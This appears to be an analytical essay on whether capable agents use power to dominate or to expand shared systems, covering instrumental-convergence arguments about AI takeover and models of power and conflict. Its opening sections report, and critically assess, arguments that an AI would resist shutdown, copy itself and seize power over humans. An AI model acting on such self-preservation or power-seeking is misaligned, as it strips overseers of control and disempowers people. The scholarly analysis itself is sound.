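# Do more capable agents use power to dominate others or to enlarge the systems they share?

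## What is the difference between dominating a shared system and expanding it?

Most agents, whether people, firms, states or AI agents, depend on resources that they share with others. In a shared system, such as a fishery, a trade network or a country, what each member has and can do depends on what the others have and do. A member can gain through domination, which means taking from the other members, weakening them or commanding them, or through expansion, which means adding to the system's total resources, links or members and benefiting from the addition. Capability is how well an agent turns its resources into results, and it isn't obvious whether greater capability favours domination or expansion. A stronger fishing fleet can drive off its rivals, but a fleet that knows the fish stock better also has more to gain from a fishery that lasts.

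For almost two decades, writers on AI risk have relied on the argument that capable agents will seek power, which leaves open whether they would use it to dominate a shared system or to expand it. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special care. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated this more generally as instrumental convergence, the claim that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones because these are useful for many purposes. Power is the usual example, since money and energy are useful both to an agent that wants to cure cancer and to one that wants to make paperclips. The concern is that a capable enough AI agent would acquire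 power in ways that harm humanity.

That last step needs its own argument, because the usefulness of power does not settle whether an agent gets it from others or with them. Omohundro's later *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes both routes in one short passage. It predicts that AI agents will have a motive to take resources held by others "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", and also a motive to find new ways of using existing resources, including solar and fusion energy. The passage lists trade alongside murder without distinguishing between them, although that difference is what matters most to the other party.

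Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the thesis into three increasingly strong claims: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents would in fact pursue it, and that they would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and he argues that the leading defences, including the mathematical theorems on power-seeking, do not establish it. To show that agents weigh several goals at once, he gives the example of money. It would serve many of his goals, and he very much hopes to be paid each month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. I would add that a salary and a robbery both yield money, so we cannot tell which to expect from the usefulness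 of money alone.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reaches the milder conclusion that the thesis contains some truth but may predict little. This is because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals. The thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of total or near-total control, but most members of a shared system are far from that position.

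### Power to and power over

The argument tends to conflate two kinds of power. "Power to" is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes it wants, while "power over" is its ability to determine what other agents do or get. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) says that domination has a "dual nature", meaning that one party's gain always disempowers somebody else, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate. An agent can gain "power to" without disempowering anyone. If a researcher finds a cure for cancer, both the researcher, who grows rich, and the patients can do more than before.

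Instrumental convergence is a claim about "power to". Bales follows Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a report on power-seeking AI, in defining power as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. The short argument that AI agents will gain power and humans will therefore lose it is invalid as it stands, because its premise is about "power to" and its conclusion would follow only if the premise were about "power over".

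Even power over other people need not hurt anyone. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. He therefore reserves "domination" for illegitimate power over someone. In the wider sense, domination means gaining by taking from others, weakening them or commanding them. This also includes theft and sabotage, which don't require the victim to obey anyone.

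Bales does think the argument can be repaired. An agent that wants "power to" may seek "power over" as a means to direct human labour, or to stop humans from shutting it down or building a rival. It may also deprive people without commanding them. A new mining technique can leave everyone with more metal, whereas an agent that steals ore, or claims the few deposits that are easy to reach, leaves others with less. Besides domination, Bales names two losses that could follow. People could lose the ability to build a good daily life, which he calls incapacitation, and humanity could lose its say in the course of civilisation, which he calls disenfranchisement. Both become much more likely if the agent has what he calls broadly scoped goals, which stretch over long periods and large scales and are always better served by more resources. He leaves open the empirical question of whether AI agents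 will have such goals.

### Is power constant-sum?

This distinction relates to an older dispute in political theory about whether power is zero-sum or variable-sum. In a zero-sum situation, one side's gain is another's equal loss; in a variable-sum situation, all can gain or all can lose. *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* (Read, 2012) traces the zero-sum view from Thucydides to the present. In *Elements of Law*, Thomas Hobbes argued that where people contend, equal powers cancel, and power is only the excess of one person's over another's. Robert Gilpin, a realist in international relations, allows that two states can both grow richer but holds that what matters in politics is how this changes their relative positions. John Mearsheimer, another realist, holds that every state's overriding goal is a larger share of world power.

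Hobbes also offers support for the other side. In *Leviathan* he defines power generally as a person's present means to obtain some future good, without mentioning anyone else's loss, and he counts eloquence and riches as power. Read attributes the conflict in Hobbes to scarcity and the lack of trust or enforceable law, not to the concept of power itself. Steven Lukes moved in the same direction between two editions of one book. In 1974 he defined power over someone as affecting that person contrary to their interests. By 2005 he held that power could affect others' interests for better or worse, and he had relabelled the harmful kind "domination". Read suspects that the first definition defeated Lukes's own purpose, because if all power harms those subject to it, the oppressed can only change places with their oppressors.

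The fullest variable-sum theory belongs to the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who compared power to bank credit. Depositors trust a bank with their savings, the bank lends them out, and the economy can grow. Citizens likewise accept new obligations to a government, which can then pursue goals it could not reach before. Parsons's example of mutual gain was the New Deal, when the American government took on a larger role in the economy and, in his view, added to the total supply of power. *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (Read, 2011), the conference version of the essay, recounts his example of mutual loss, McCarthyism, the campaign of accusations against supposed communists in the 1950s. It destroyed trust in government much as a panic destroys a bank, when everyone withdraws at once and no one gains what the others lose. Parsons's theory includes the constant-sum view as the special case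 of a political order in which nobody creates anything new.

Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Gilpin and Mearsheimer are talking about relative power, which is constant-sum because shares of a total must add up to one. Absolute power, the amount an agent has regardless of what others have, can rise for everyone. Read's doctoral dissertation, *Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988), similarly argues that a universal increase in power is possible in principle if power means the capacity to carry out one's intentions, but incoherent if it means only control of others. The claim about control may be too hasty. David Baldwin, a critic of the realists whom Read discusses, observes that A's ability to influence B can grow at the same time as B's ability to influence A, as when two countries come to depend on each other's trade.

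The total power in a system can grow without most of its members gaining any. Read complains that Parsons is like an economist who can track national income but has nothing to say about the median household. If a ruling few take the whole increase, the variable-sum theorist will still count it as a success.

### Share and total

A simple identity keeps both quantities in view:

holding = share × total

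In a made-up example, an agent starts with 20% of a system worth 100. If it expands the system, the total grows to 150, but the agent's share slips to 16% because others grow faster. If it dominates the others instead, its share rises to 30%, but the conflict shrinks the total to 70.

| | Agent's share | Total | Agent's holding | Everyone else's holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 100 | 20 | 80 |
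| After expansion | 16% | 150 | 24 | 126 |
| After domination | 30% | 70 | 21 | 49 |

Expansion raises the agent's absolute power from 20 to 24, while domination raises it only to 21. Domination gives the agent more relative power, 30% compared with 16% under expansion. The choice makes a far larger difference to the others, who lose 31 under domination while the agent gains 1.

The result depends heavily on how much the conflict destroys. If the total stayed at 100, a 30% share would be worth 30, and domination would be better on both measures. If the total fell to 80, the two options would give the same holding. Below about 67, the agent would have done better to leave things alone. The self-interested case for expansion therefore depends partly on how destructive fighting is, and it would not apply to an agent that could take from others while destroying little.

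An agent might care about its share for two reasons. First, some goods are positional, such as glory, which Hobbes described as the sense of one's own power above a rival's, and an agent that wants those goods has to be ahead. Second, an agent that doesn't care about rank may still want a larger share if it expects a fight later, since relative strength helps decide who wins. Read treats this second reason as the realists' best argument, and he thinks it should "not be either quickly dismissed or quickly embraced". The argument applies only to the extent that a future conflict is likely and present resources would decide it.

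Bales describes a possible future in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI agents build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humans might have no less absolute power than they do today, but their share of the total would be close to zero. Bales counts this as disenfranchisement, though he grants that some would deny that it disempowers anyone.

The identity works best for things that people can count, such as grain, energy or money. Bales avoids the term "zero-sum" partly because a gain in power and the matching loss may have no common measure. Baldwin argues that a statement about power means little unless it specifies who can get whom to do what, and how.

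### Producing, fighting and predicting

Capability also needs a careful definition, because an agent can be good at one thing and poor at another. Skill at producing raises what the agent can add to the total. Skill at fighting raises the share it can seize or defend, and may reduce the effort and losses involved in seizing it. Baldwin argues that such skills do not transfer freely, since superior military resources can be effective in one situation and worse than useless in another.

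Skill at predicting others can help an agent either dominate a shared system or expand it. An agent that can predict what its partners want, and whether they will keep their word, can make deals that others would miss. The same skill helps it deceive its partners or shape what they want. Lukes thought shaping what others want was the supreme exercise of power, because no open conflict arises. So knowing only that an agent has become "more capable" gives no reason to expect either domination or expansion. It matters which skill has grown, and by how much compared with the rest.

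Bales's argument depends on such unevenness. An agent that is too weak cannot gain power over humans. One that outdoes them at everything has little use for their labour and little to fear from them, so it has less reason to command them, though it might still take their resources. He places a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, and concedes that it may not exist. But an agent could be strong in the skills needed to seize power and weak in others, and would then have both the means to command people and something to gain by it.

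An agent can also dominate and expand at once. An empire that builds a road helps merchants reach new markets and soldiers reach revolts. Read finds an early case in Michael Mann's reconstruction of the first states, around 3000 BC. Mann, a sociologist who drew on Parsons, describes those states as an enormous creation of collective power. He speculates that most people outside the ruling elite lost by it, because they could no longer escape their social and territorial ties and so had to accept civilisation on its terms. In Machiavelli's Rome, the Senate and the people could gain power together, but only by conquering someone else. This was expansion for the Romans, but counting the conquered as well makes it look much closer to domination.

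### What could tip the choice

Formal models can vary the conditions of this choice one at a time. One condition is what the agent wants. In the invented example above, an agent that wants a larger holding makes the opposite choice from one that wants a larger share. Another is how easily the agent can take from others. Bales notes that war can harm even the victor, and that humans would probably retaliate against an AI agent that used force and might have other AI systems on their side. Where force would do the agent a lot of harm, trade may be the better way to benefit from other people's work.

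How far ahead an agent looks also matters. Seizure brings gains sooner than growth does, so an agent that gives little weight to the future will tend to seize. The prospect of later rounds can also restrain the loser of a contest. Mark Haugaard, another theorist Read discusses, argues that the losers of a democratic election accept defeat because they may win the next one, which gives both sides an interest in keeping the rules.

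The remaining condition is whether the other members can leave and do tolerably well elsewhere. If they can, an agent that takes too much will end up with a large share of a system that produces very little. Mann's early subjects did not have the option to leave on those terms. An agent also loses much less if it can replace the people who leave with newcomers or machines.

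## What happens when agents can spend power to strengthen or weaken each other?

In Michael Poulshock's *An Abstract Model of Historical Processes* (2016), every agent can keep its power, spend it to strengthen another agent, or spend it to weaken another agent. Helping and harming draw on the same stock, so power spent on an attack can't go to a partner. An agent therefore chooses between expansion and domination by how it divides its power. Poulshock (2019) restated the model in *The Foundations of Political Realism* as a theory of how states and other agents compete for power.

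### The rules of the model

Poulshock defines power as an agent's ability to affect the power of other agents. The definition is recursive on purpose, and it says nothing about what the power consists of. Money and soldiers both count, to the extent that they can raise or lower somebody else's stock. On this basis the 2016 paper makes six postulates:

1. Two agents that help each other both gain power.
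2. Power has more effect on its target when an agent uses it to harm than when it uses it to help.
3. Agents want more power in absolute terms, and they also want more than the others have.
4. Agents go on interacting indefinitely and can't be certain about the future.
5. The larger a change in an agent's tactics, the less likely it is, because relationships are slow to change. Poulshock calls this social inertia.
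6. Agents act in their own interest and assume that the others do too.

An agent's tactic is a list of the fractions of its power that it spends on each agent, itself included, with a minus sign for harm. Ignoring the signs, the fractions must add up to one. The tactic matrix T has one such list in each column, and a second list, s, holds the agents' sizes, meaning how much power each has. The "law of motion" then gives everyone's size one step later:

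s(t+1) = (T ∘ M) s(t)

M holds the multipliers, and the symbol ∘ means that each entry of T is multiplied by the entry in the same place in M. The multiplier is β for help, μ for harm and λ for power that an agent keeps. For any one agent the law comes to this:

new size = λ × power kept + β × help received − μ × harm received

An agent dies if its size would fall below zero, and its size then stays at zero. β is greater than 1 because a gift or a purchase is usually worth more to the recipient than to the giver. In Poulshock's example, someone who pays a dollar for a pound of apples values the apples more than the dollar, while the seller values them less. μ is greater than β because Poulshock assumes that destroying value is easier than creating it.

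In an example from the 2016 paper, three agents have sizes 0.3, 1 and 0.6, with β at 1.2 and μ at 3. The smallest agent uses 10% of its power to attack the largest and gives 20% to the middle one. The largest gives 10% to each of the others, and the middle agent keeps all its power. One step later the sizes are 0.33, 0.71 and 0.79, so the middle agent is now the largest. The agent that started largest lost 0.09 to the attack and 0.20 through its gifts, and it received nothing from the others.

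In this model, an attacker gains nothing from the attack itself. The power it spends and whatever it destroys are both lost, so any motive to attack has to come from what the agent wants. The model therefore covers weakening a rival but leaves out theft and conquest. Poulshock later simulated Russia's invasion of Ukraine in *National Power as Network Flow* (2022) and noted that he had not included the large transfer of wealth that annexation would bring.

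### What the agents want

Each agent judges a situation by this utility function, in which the sum runs over all agents, including itself:

u_i = s_i^α / Σ s_j²

This is the product of two parts, s_i² / Σ s_j² and s_i^(α−2). The first part measures relative power as the agent's contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration. The second part rewards absolute power. The exponent α sets the balance between them, and Poulshock limits it to values from 2 to 3. When α is 2, the second part equals 1, so only relative power matters.

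When α is only slightly above 2, relative power still matters far more to an agent than shared growth. If two equal agents with α = 2.25 both double in size, each one's utility rises by 19%. If only one of them changes, shrinking by half, the other's utility rises by 60%. At α = 3, halving the rival still raises an agent's utility by 60%, but doubling together raises it by 100%, so the agent prefers shared growth.

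Because the formula squares the sizes, an agent's utility also depends on how the rest of the power is divided. The Trebuchet's *The Math of Power Structures*, a summary of the current theory, describes an agent that prefers two weaker rivals to a single strong one even when its own share of the power is the same. An agent of size 1 has a utility of 0.5 against one rival of size 1, and 0.67 against two rivals of size 0.5.

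This affects the invented example in which expansion left an agent with 24 and everyone else with 126, while domination left them with 21 and 49. If "everyone else" is a single rival, an agent with this utility function would choose domination unless α were above 13, far outside the permitted range. If "everyone else" is a thousand equal agents, it would choose expansion if α were above about 2.2. Such an agent has a strong reason to hold back one large neighbour but very little reason to hold back growth spread thinly over many.

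Utility describes a single moment. To compare whole futures, the 2016 paper adds up an agent's utilities over all later steps, weighting each by a discount factor δ:

score = (1 − δ) × Σ δ^t u_i(t)

In that version, Poulshock also discounts outcomes that would need an unlikely change of tactics. He now calls the discounted score PrinceRank, after Machiavelli's *The Prince* and Google's PageRank algorithm. The Trebuchet points out that an agent using PrinceRank may attack, even with no immediate gain, to stop a rival from growing stronger later.

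### Two agents and one step

In his 2019 paper, Poulshock uses β = 2, μ = 3, λ = 1 and α = 2.25. The following example uses those values but is not from his paper. Agents A and B both start at size 1. Each keeps 90% of its power and spends the remaining 10% helping or attacking the other. An agent ends at 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.1 if the other helps it, and at 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 if the other attacks it.

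| | A's size | B's size | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both help | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| A attacks, B helps | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Both attack | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by attacking, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual help to mutual attack. Poulshock likens the two-agent case to a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

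This is an odd version of the dilemma, though. When B helps, A ends at 1.1 whether it helps or attacks, since it spends its 0.1 either way, but attacking leaves B with less power. That raises A's utility for any value of α, so in a single step even an agent that cares a great deal about absolute power does better to attack than to help. If it can also keep all its power, then with these numbers keeping it beats attacking once α is above about 4.1, whatever the other agent does.

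α does change how an agent ranks outcomes. Suppose A compares mutual help with a raid on a passive neighbour that spends none of its power. The raid leaves A at 0.9 and the neighbour at 0.7.

| α | A's utility from mutual help | A's utility from the raid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2.25 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

A values the raid and mutual help equally when (1.1/0.9)^α = 2.42/1.30, which gives an α of about 3.1. A prefers the raid when α is lower, even though the raid shrinks A, and mutual help when α is higher. Poulshock's range for α stops at 3, so with these multipliers every agent he allows would prefer the raid. Raising that limit slightly would admit agents that prefer mutual help.

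According to Poulshock, agents reciprocate help if they look far enough ahead. In the example, if every round offered the same payoffs and a single betrayal led to permanent mutual attack, A would do best to keep helping as long as its discount factor was at least 0.79. But sizes carry over between rounds. After a betrayal, B's size is 0.6 and A's is 1.1, and if both then spend 10% a round on fighting, B is dead two rounds later and A has the system to itself. Taking this into account raises the discount factor A needs to about 0.95. The prospect of later rounds restrains an agent much less if its first attack also cripples the other side's ability to retaliate.

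B could retaliate with more than 10%. It could destroy A by spending a little over half of its remaining power, although A's next attack would destroy B in the same step. If A believed that B would do this, it would have good reason not to start attacking.

### Hubs, great powers and rebels

With more than two agents, an agent can have preferences about who helps whom. In Poulshock's 2019 paper, an agent prefers to be at the centre of a hub, where all the others give to it and it gives them less in return.

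An example using his multipliers can show why. Suppose four agents start at size 1. Three of them give 10% of their power to the fourth, the hub, which gives 6% of its own back to each. The hub grows to 1.42 and the others to 1.02, so everyone gains. The total rises from 4 to 4.48, and the hub's share of it from 25% to 32%. The hub gains both absolute and relative power without harming anyone, which neither option in the two-agent game allowed.

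The other three might still object, because each has a utility of 0.20 under the hub and would have had 0.25 if nobody had given anything. The hub's growth outweighs the 2% that each has gained. Agents that cared only about their own size would accept the arrangement. Agents with Poulshock's utility function would accept it only if they expected something worse otherwise, such as an attack by the hub.

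Poulshock finds that great powers of nearly equal size may prefer to cooperate, while unequal ones have a motive to fight, because the larger agent gives more when it helps and destroys more when it attacks. Suppose A starts at 2 and B at 1, with both again spending 10%. Mutual help leaves them at 2.0 and 1.3, so B catches up. Mutual attack leaves them at 1.5 and 0.3. A's utility is 0.84 in the first case and 1.06 in the second, so A prefers mutual attack to mutual help that lets B gain on it. In a single step, a lead of about 12% is enough to produce this preference. Scholars of international relations call this concern the problem of relative gains.

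Weak agents gain from rebelling only if they do it together. Suppose there is one agent of size 3 and three of size 1, all passive. Each weak agent has a utility of 0.083. If one of them attacks the strong agent with 10% of its power, its utility falls to 0.078, because it spends power on damage that helps the other two as much as itself. If all three attack, each gets 0.115. But a weak agent that sat out while the other two attacked would get 0.119, so each would prefer to leave the rebellion to the others, even though the strong agent doesn't retaliate in any of these cases.

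### Giving one agent better multipliers

A big agent in this model has more power than a small one but is no better at using it, because all agents have the same β, μ and λ. The 2016 paper also gives all agents the same α, for simplicity. The 2022 paper mentions that β and λ could vary by country but uses one value of each for the whole world. Testing the effect of capability would require giving one agent its own multipliers.

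A higher β can be bad for the agent that has it. Suppose A becomes better at helping, so each unit it gives is worth 3 to B instead of 2. If both still give 10%, all the extra benefit goes to B. A ends at 1.1 and B at 1.2, and A's utility drops from 0.51 to 0.47. A gains only if it can change the terms, for instance by giving about 6.7%, which now gives B the same benefit as 10% did before. Then A ends at 1.13, B at 1.1, and A's utility is 0.53.

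The result is different if A is better at using the help it receives. If each unit that B gives it is worth 3, A ends at 1.2 and B at 1.1, for a utility of 0.57. A would now lose 0.13 in going from mutual help to mutual attack, compared with 0.07 before. In the simple repeated game with fixed payoffs, the discount factor that A needs to keep helping falls from 0.79 to 0.68. A's greater skill at using help therefore makes cooperation easier to sustain, though A would still gain from attacking if there were only one step.

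A higher μ has a larger effect. If A's μ doubles from 3 to 6, so that its attacks do twice the usual damage, mutual attack leaves A at 0.6 and B at 0.3. A's utility is then 0.70, compared with 0.51 from mutual help, so A prefers mutual attack and no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma. Raising μ to about 3.9 is enough to reverse A's preference. With μ at 6, A's skill at using help would have to rise from 2 to about 5.7 before it preferred mutual help again.

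Greater skill at fighting therefore changes an agent's choice more easily than greater skill at producing, at least when α is 2.25. At α = 3, the agent with the doubled μ would still prefer mutual help, by 0.55 to 0.48. In this model, a capable fighter is dangerous mainly when it also cares a lot about being ahead.

### What supports the numbers

Poulshock chose the 2019 parameter values because they produced the behaviour he wanted. His results therefore show that these assumptions can produce hubs, rivalries and joint rebellions, but not that the same causes are at work among real agents.

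Three years later Poulshock estimated the multipliers from data on the wealth, trade and wars of 193 countries between 1995 and 2020, using national wealth as a stand-in for power. He put β at 1.392, λ at 1.025 and μ at around 30. The value of λ comes from a straight line fitted to very scattered data. The line suggests that a country without any trade would grow by about 2.5% a year. He then picked the β that best reproduced the wealth figures. Countries that trade more grow faster in these data, but growth may also cause trade.

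The figure for μ is much rougher. Nobody had data on what each side spends and destroys in a war, so Poulshock looked at ten countries with major internal conflicts, treating each as a state that spends its military budget on destroying itself. He compared that budget with the gap between the country's actual wealth and the wealth peacetime growth would have produced. The average over 40 country-years was 27.4, which he rounded up to 30, partly because he had left out some high outliers.

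He argues that a fivefold error in μ would hardly affect his simulations, because wars between states are rare. But the error would matter a great deal to an agent deciding whether to start a war. With μ at 30, an agent could spend about 3.4% of its power to wipe out an equally powerful agent that kept all of its own. With μ at 6, it would have to spend 17%.

The same data show fewer destructive links than the one-step example would suggest. Only a few dozen of the links between the 193 countries in 2020 were destructive, and those were too faint to see on Poulshock's chart. He counted only the largest conflicts, those averaging more than 25,000 deaths a year, so the true number is higher. Still, most states trade with neighbours they could attack. They may be far-sighted, afraid of retaliation, or less concerned with being ahead than an α of 2.25 implies. We can't distinguish between these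 explanations using the data, because the 2022 paper estimates the effects of states' actions but doesn't predict the actions themselves.

The results also depend heavily on the assumption that harming is easier than helping. With β at 2 and α at 2.25, raiding a passive neighbour beats mutual help only if μ is above about 1.45. At μ = 1, an agent would do better to keep its power than to raid with it. Whether destruction is that easy depends on defences, which the model doesn't include. An agent that keeps its power at home is no better protected than one that gives it away, so walls, deterrent forces and computer security count only as part of an agent's total size.

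### How agents choose

The 2019 paper has no rule for how agents choose their tactics. It can rank the structures an agent might like to be in, but it can't predict which will form. In a hub, for example, every agent would like to be the centre, but at most one can be.

The 2016 version did have a procedure for predicting what agents do next. Poulshock generates many random sequences of tactics for all agents and discards any that would leave some agent worse off than it could guarantee itself by thinking only of the next move. He treats the first step of each remaining sequence as a candidate for what happens next, giving more weight to sequences in which tactics change little. This yields probabilities for the next step, and repeating the process produces a tree of possible histories. He had not tested the procedure against real histories. It also assumes that agents have perfect information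 and unlimited ability to calculate, so it cannot represent differences in how well they predict others.

Other models simplify what agents can do in order to settle how they choose. Li and Morse (2016), in *Game of Power Allocation on Networks*, also let countries divide their power between themselves, their friends and their adversaries. A country is safe if the power on its side exceeds what its adversaries direct at it. It cares first about its own survival, but also wants its friends safe and its adversaries unsafe. Li and Morse prove that such a game always has an equilibrium, a set of choices that no country would want to change on its own, by constructing one. Each pair of adversaries in turn commits equal amounts against each other until one of them has nothing left, and any leftover power stays in reserve. In that equilibrium, no power goes to friends. The model also fixes total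 power and the list of friends and enemies, so no country can expand the system even if it wants to.

In Hiller's *Friends and enemies* (2017), agents choose their friends to extract payoffs from weaker enemies. In equilibrium, either everyone is friends with everyone or the agents split into camps whose members are friends with each other and enemies of everyone else. Hiller then adds a stricter condition, that no group of agents could gain by changing course together. The only outcomes that can meet it have a single agent opposed by all the others. This is less comforting than the joint rebellion, because the agent they gang up on need not be a tyrant and may be targeted only because it is weak.

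People playing a similar game are more peaceable than one would expect from the one-step arithmetic. Skaggs and Crandall (2025) used the Junior High Game to compare people with artificial agents in *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics*. Players keep tokens, give them to others or attack with them. Each player tries to become popular, and a popular player's tokens have more effect. Unlike in Poulshock's game, a successful attack adds to the attacker's popularity as well as reducing the victim's, and tokens that a player keeps block attacks. Attacking is the fastest way to gain popularity if the others neither defend themselves nor retaliate.

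Eight experienced players took part in eight games, each with four people and four artificial agents modelled on earlier human players. The people spent 60% of their tokens on giving, 25% on keeping and 15% on attacking. The agents spent 75% on giving and 5% on attacking. From the fifth round on, the agents were slightly more popular than the people on average. Skaggs and Crandall tentatively suggest that this was because some of the people were very aggressive and lost popularity in the fights that followed. In one game, two people quarrelled. In the next round, most of the remaining players, human and artificial, joined the better-connected one in attacking the less connected one, who stayed weak for the rest of the game.

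Groups made up only of another kind of agent, whose strategies came from simulated evolution, gave away most of their tokens and hardly ever attacked. They ended up more popular on average and more equal than human groups. Skaggs and Crandall caution that a high average doesn't show that a strategy is robust, and a group in which generous agents meet only each other is a weak test of how they would fare against an aggressor.

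## Does greater strength lead an agent to produce or to fight?

Attackers in Poulshock's model destroy power but never take it, so the model can't show whether a strong agent would rather produce goods or steal them. The economics of conflict centres on that choice. In its standard models, each agent splits a fixed stock of resources, such as labour, between producing goods and fighting over what everyone has produced. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) trace the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who modelled it in 1954 and found almost no followers for decades.

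"Fighting" here means any effort to take goods from others or protect one's own. It includes lawsuits, lobbying and election campaigns as well as war. These efforts change who gets the goods without producing more of them.

### How effort turns into a share

The models need a rule that turns fighting effort into results, which economists call a contest success function. The most common one is the ratio form. If agents A and B put efforts F_A and F_B into fighting, then:

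share of A = F_A^m / (F_A^m + F_B^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive fighting is. If A puts 100 units into fighting and B puts in 50, A gets 67% of the goods when m is 1 and 80% when m is 2. The formula can also give A's chance of winning everything, which a risk-neutral agent values the same as a guaranteed share of that size.

Jack Hirshleifer, one of the founders of the field, thought that economists had overlooked an equally interesting alternative. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed a difference form, in which only the gap between the two efforts matters:

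share of A = 1 / (1 + e^(k(F_B − F_A)))

When k is 0.04, an agent that puts in 100 against an opponent's 50 gets 88%, and so does one that puts in 1,050 against 1,000. The ratio form would give the second agent only 51% when m is 1.

The two forms differ most for an agent that doesn't fight. Under the ratio form, it loses everything as soon as the other side makes any effort. Mutual disarmament therefore can't last, because whoever makes the first tiny effort goes from half of the goods to all of them. An agent that doesn't resist still keeps something under the difference form because, Hirshleifer argues, even an unopposed victor has to find the spoils and carry them off.

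In one of his examples, the prize is worth 100 to each side, k is 0.04, and neither side fights. In another, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more spends about 66, and the other gives up without fighting and keeps 6.7% of the prize. So one agent can dominate another without a battle because it wants the prize more.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and victors who tire. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of either form. Any result that depends on the size of m therefore rests on an assumption about how decisive fighting is.

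### The paradox of power

Suppose A has 280 units of resources and B has 120. The numbers are made up, but the model is a basic one from Garfinkel and Skaperdas's survey. Each unit can produce one unit of goods or one unit of fighting effort. All goods go into a common pool, which the agents divide by the ratio form with m = 1.

Each agent will fight up to the point where one more unit of effort no longer pays. For A, that unit raises its share of the pool by F_B / (F_A + F_B)². It also makes the pool one unit smaller, and A would have received F_A / (F_A + F_B) of that unit. The gain equals the loss when:

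F_B × pool = F_A × (F_A + F_B)

B's condition is the same with A and B swapped. Both conditions can hold only if the two efforts are equal, and the pool must then equal their sum. Since the pool and the efforts add up to 400, the pool is 200 and each agent fights with 100. A has 180 units left for production and B has 20, but each receives 100 units of goods. A therefore gets half of the goods, although it started with 70% of the resources.

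Hirshleifer (1991) named this tendency in *The Paradox of Power*. He argues that it occurs because poorer contenders have good reason to fight harder. In the example, B puts 83% of its resources into fighting and A puts in 36%. Regardless of wealth, either agent gives up one unit of production for each unit of effort it puts into fighting. But because A is wealthier, it has more left over to produce with, and B can take part of what A makes.

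B gains relative power this way but no absolute power. If both agents had produced in peace and kept what they made, B would have had 120 instead of 100, and A would have had 280.

The result changes as fighting becomes more decisive. With m at 2, each agent would put 133 into fighting if it could, but B has only 120. B therefore puts in all 120, and A responds with slightly less than 133.

| m | A fights with | B fights with | Goods produced | A gets | B gets |
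|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 120 | 120 | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 133 | 120 | 147 | 81 | 66 |
| 4 | 150 | 120 | 130 | 92 | 38 |

Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough. In this example, A's share of the goods exceeds its initial 70% share of resources only when m is above about 3.8. Of the rows in the table, A gets the most goods when m is 1. More decisive conflict can therefore increase the stronger agent's relative power while reducing its absolute power.

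An equal split also requires that B is not too weak. With m at 1, B needs more than a third of A's resources. If A has 1,000 and B has 10, B fights with all 10, A fights with about 90, and A gets 90% of the goods. B still ends up with about 90 units, nine times what it started with. With m at 2, A would fight with only 57 and get 97%. So in this model, a very strong agent puts nearly all its resources into production and still gets nearly all the goods. An agent with a small army may therefore still be dominating others.

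### Skill at producing and skill at fighting

Having more resources is different from being better at using them. Suppose both agents have 200 units, m is 1, and A learns to make two units of goods from each unit of resources. Each unit A puts into fighting could now have made two units of goods instead of one, so A cuts its fighting from 100 to 88. B now has a larger pool to fight over, so it raises its fighting from 100 to 124. The pool grows from 200 to 300, of which A gets 124 and B gets 176.

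Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, showed more generally that, other things being equal, an agent has less power the more its resources are worth in production. "Power" here means relative power, which is the agent's chance of winning or its share. A's absolute power did rise in the example, though, from 100 to 124.

Skill at fighting has the opposite effect on A's share. The next table compares the two kinds of skill. When A is twice as good at fighting, each unit of its fighting effort counts as two.

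| A's skill | A fights with | B fights with | Goods produced | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as B's | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Twice as good at producing | 88 | 124 | 300 | 124 | 176 |
| Twice as good at fighting | 83 | 117 | 200 | 117 | 83 |
| Twice as good at both | 75 | 150 | 300 | 150 | 150 |

An agent that is twice as good at both is in the same position as one with twice the resources, so the paradox of power applies and the two agents split the goods equally. If A is a times as good as B at fighting and b times as good at producing, the shares work out as:

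A's share / B's share = √(a / b)

In this model, A's share rises only if its skill at fighting grows faster than its skill at producing. If both skills grow at the same rate, A gains in absolute terms, but so does its rival. Anyone who claims that greater capability brings domination therefore has to give a further reason to expect fighting skill to grow faster.

The table also shows that A's choice of skill depends on its goal. If A wants the largest holding, it should learn to produce, since that gives it 124 units instead of 117. If it wants the largest share, it should learn to fight, since that gives it 59% instead of 41%. But A keeps only 24 of the 100 extra units that its better production creates, and B receives the rest. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that insecure property diverts investment from innovation to appropriation. This discourages innovation even where no elite blocks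 it to protect its position.

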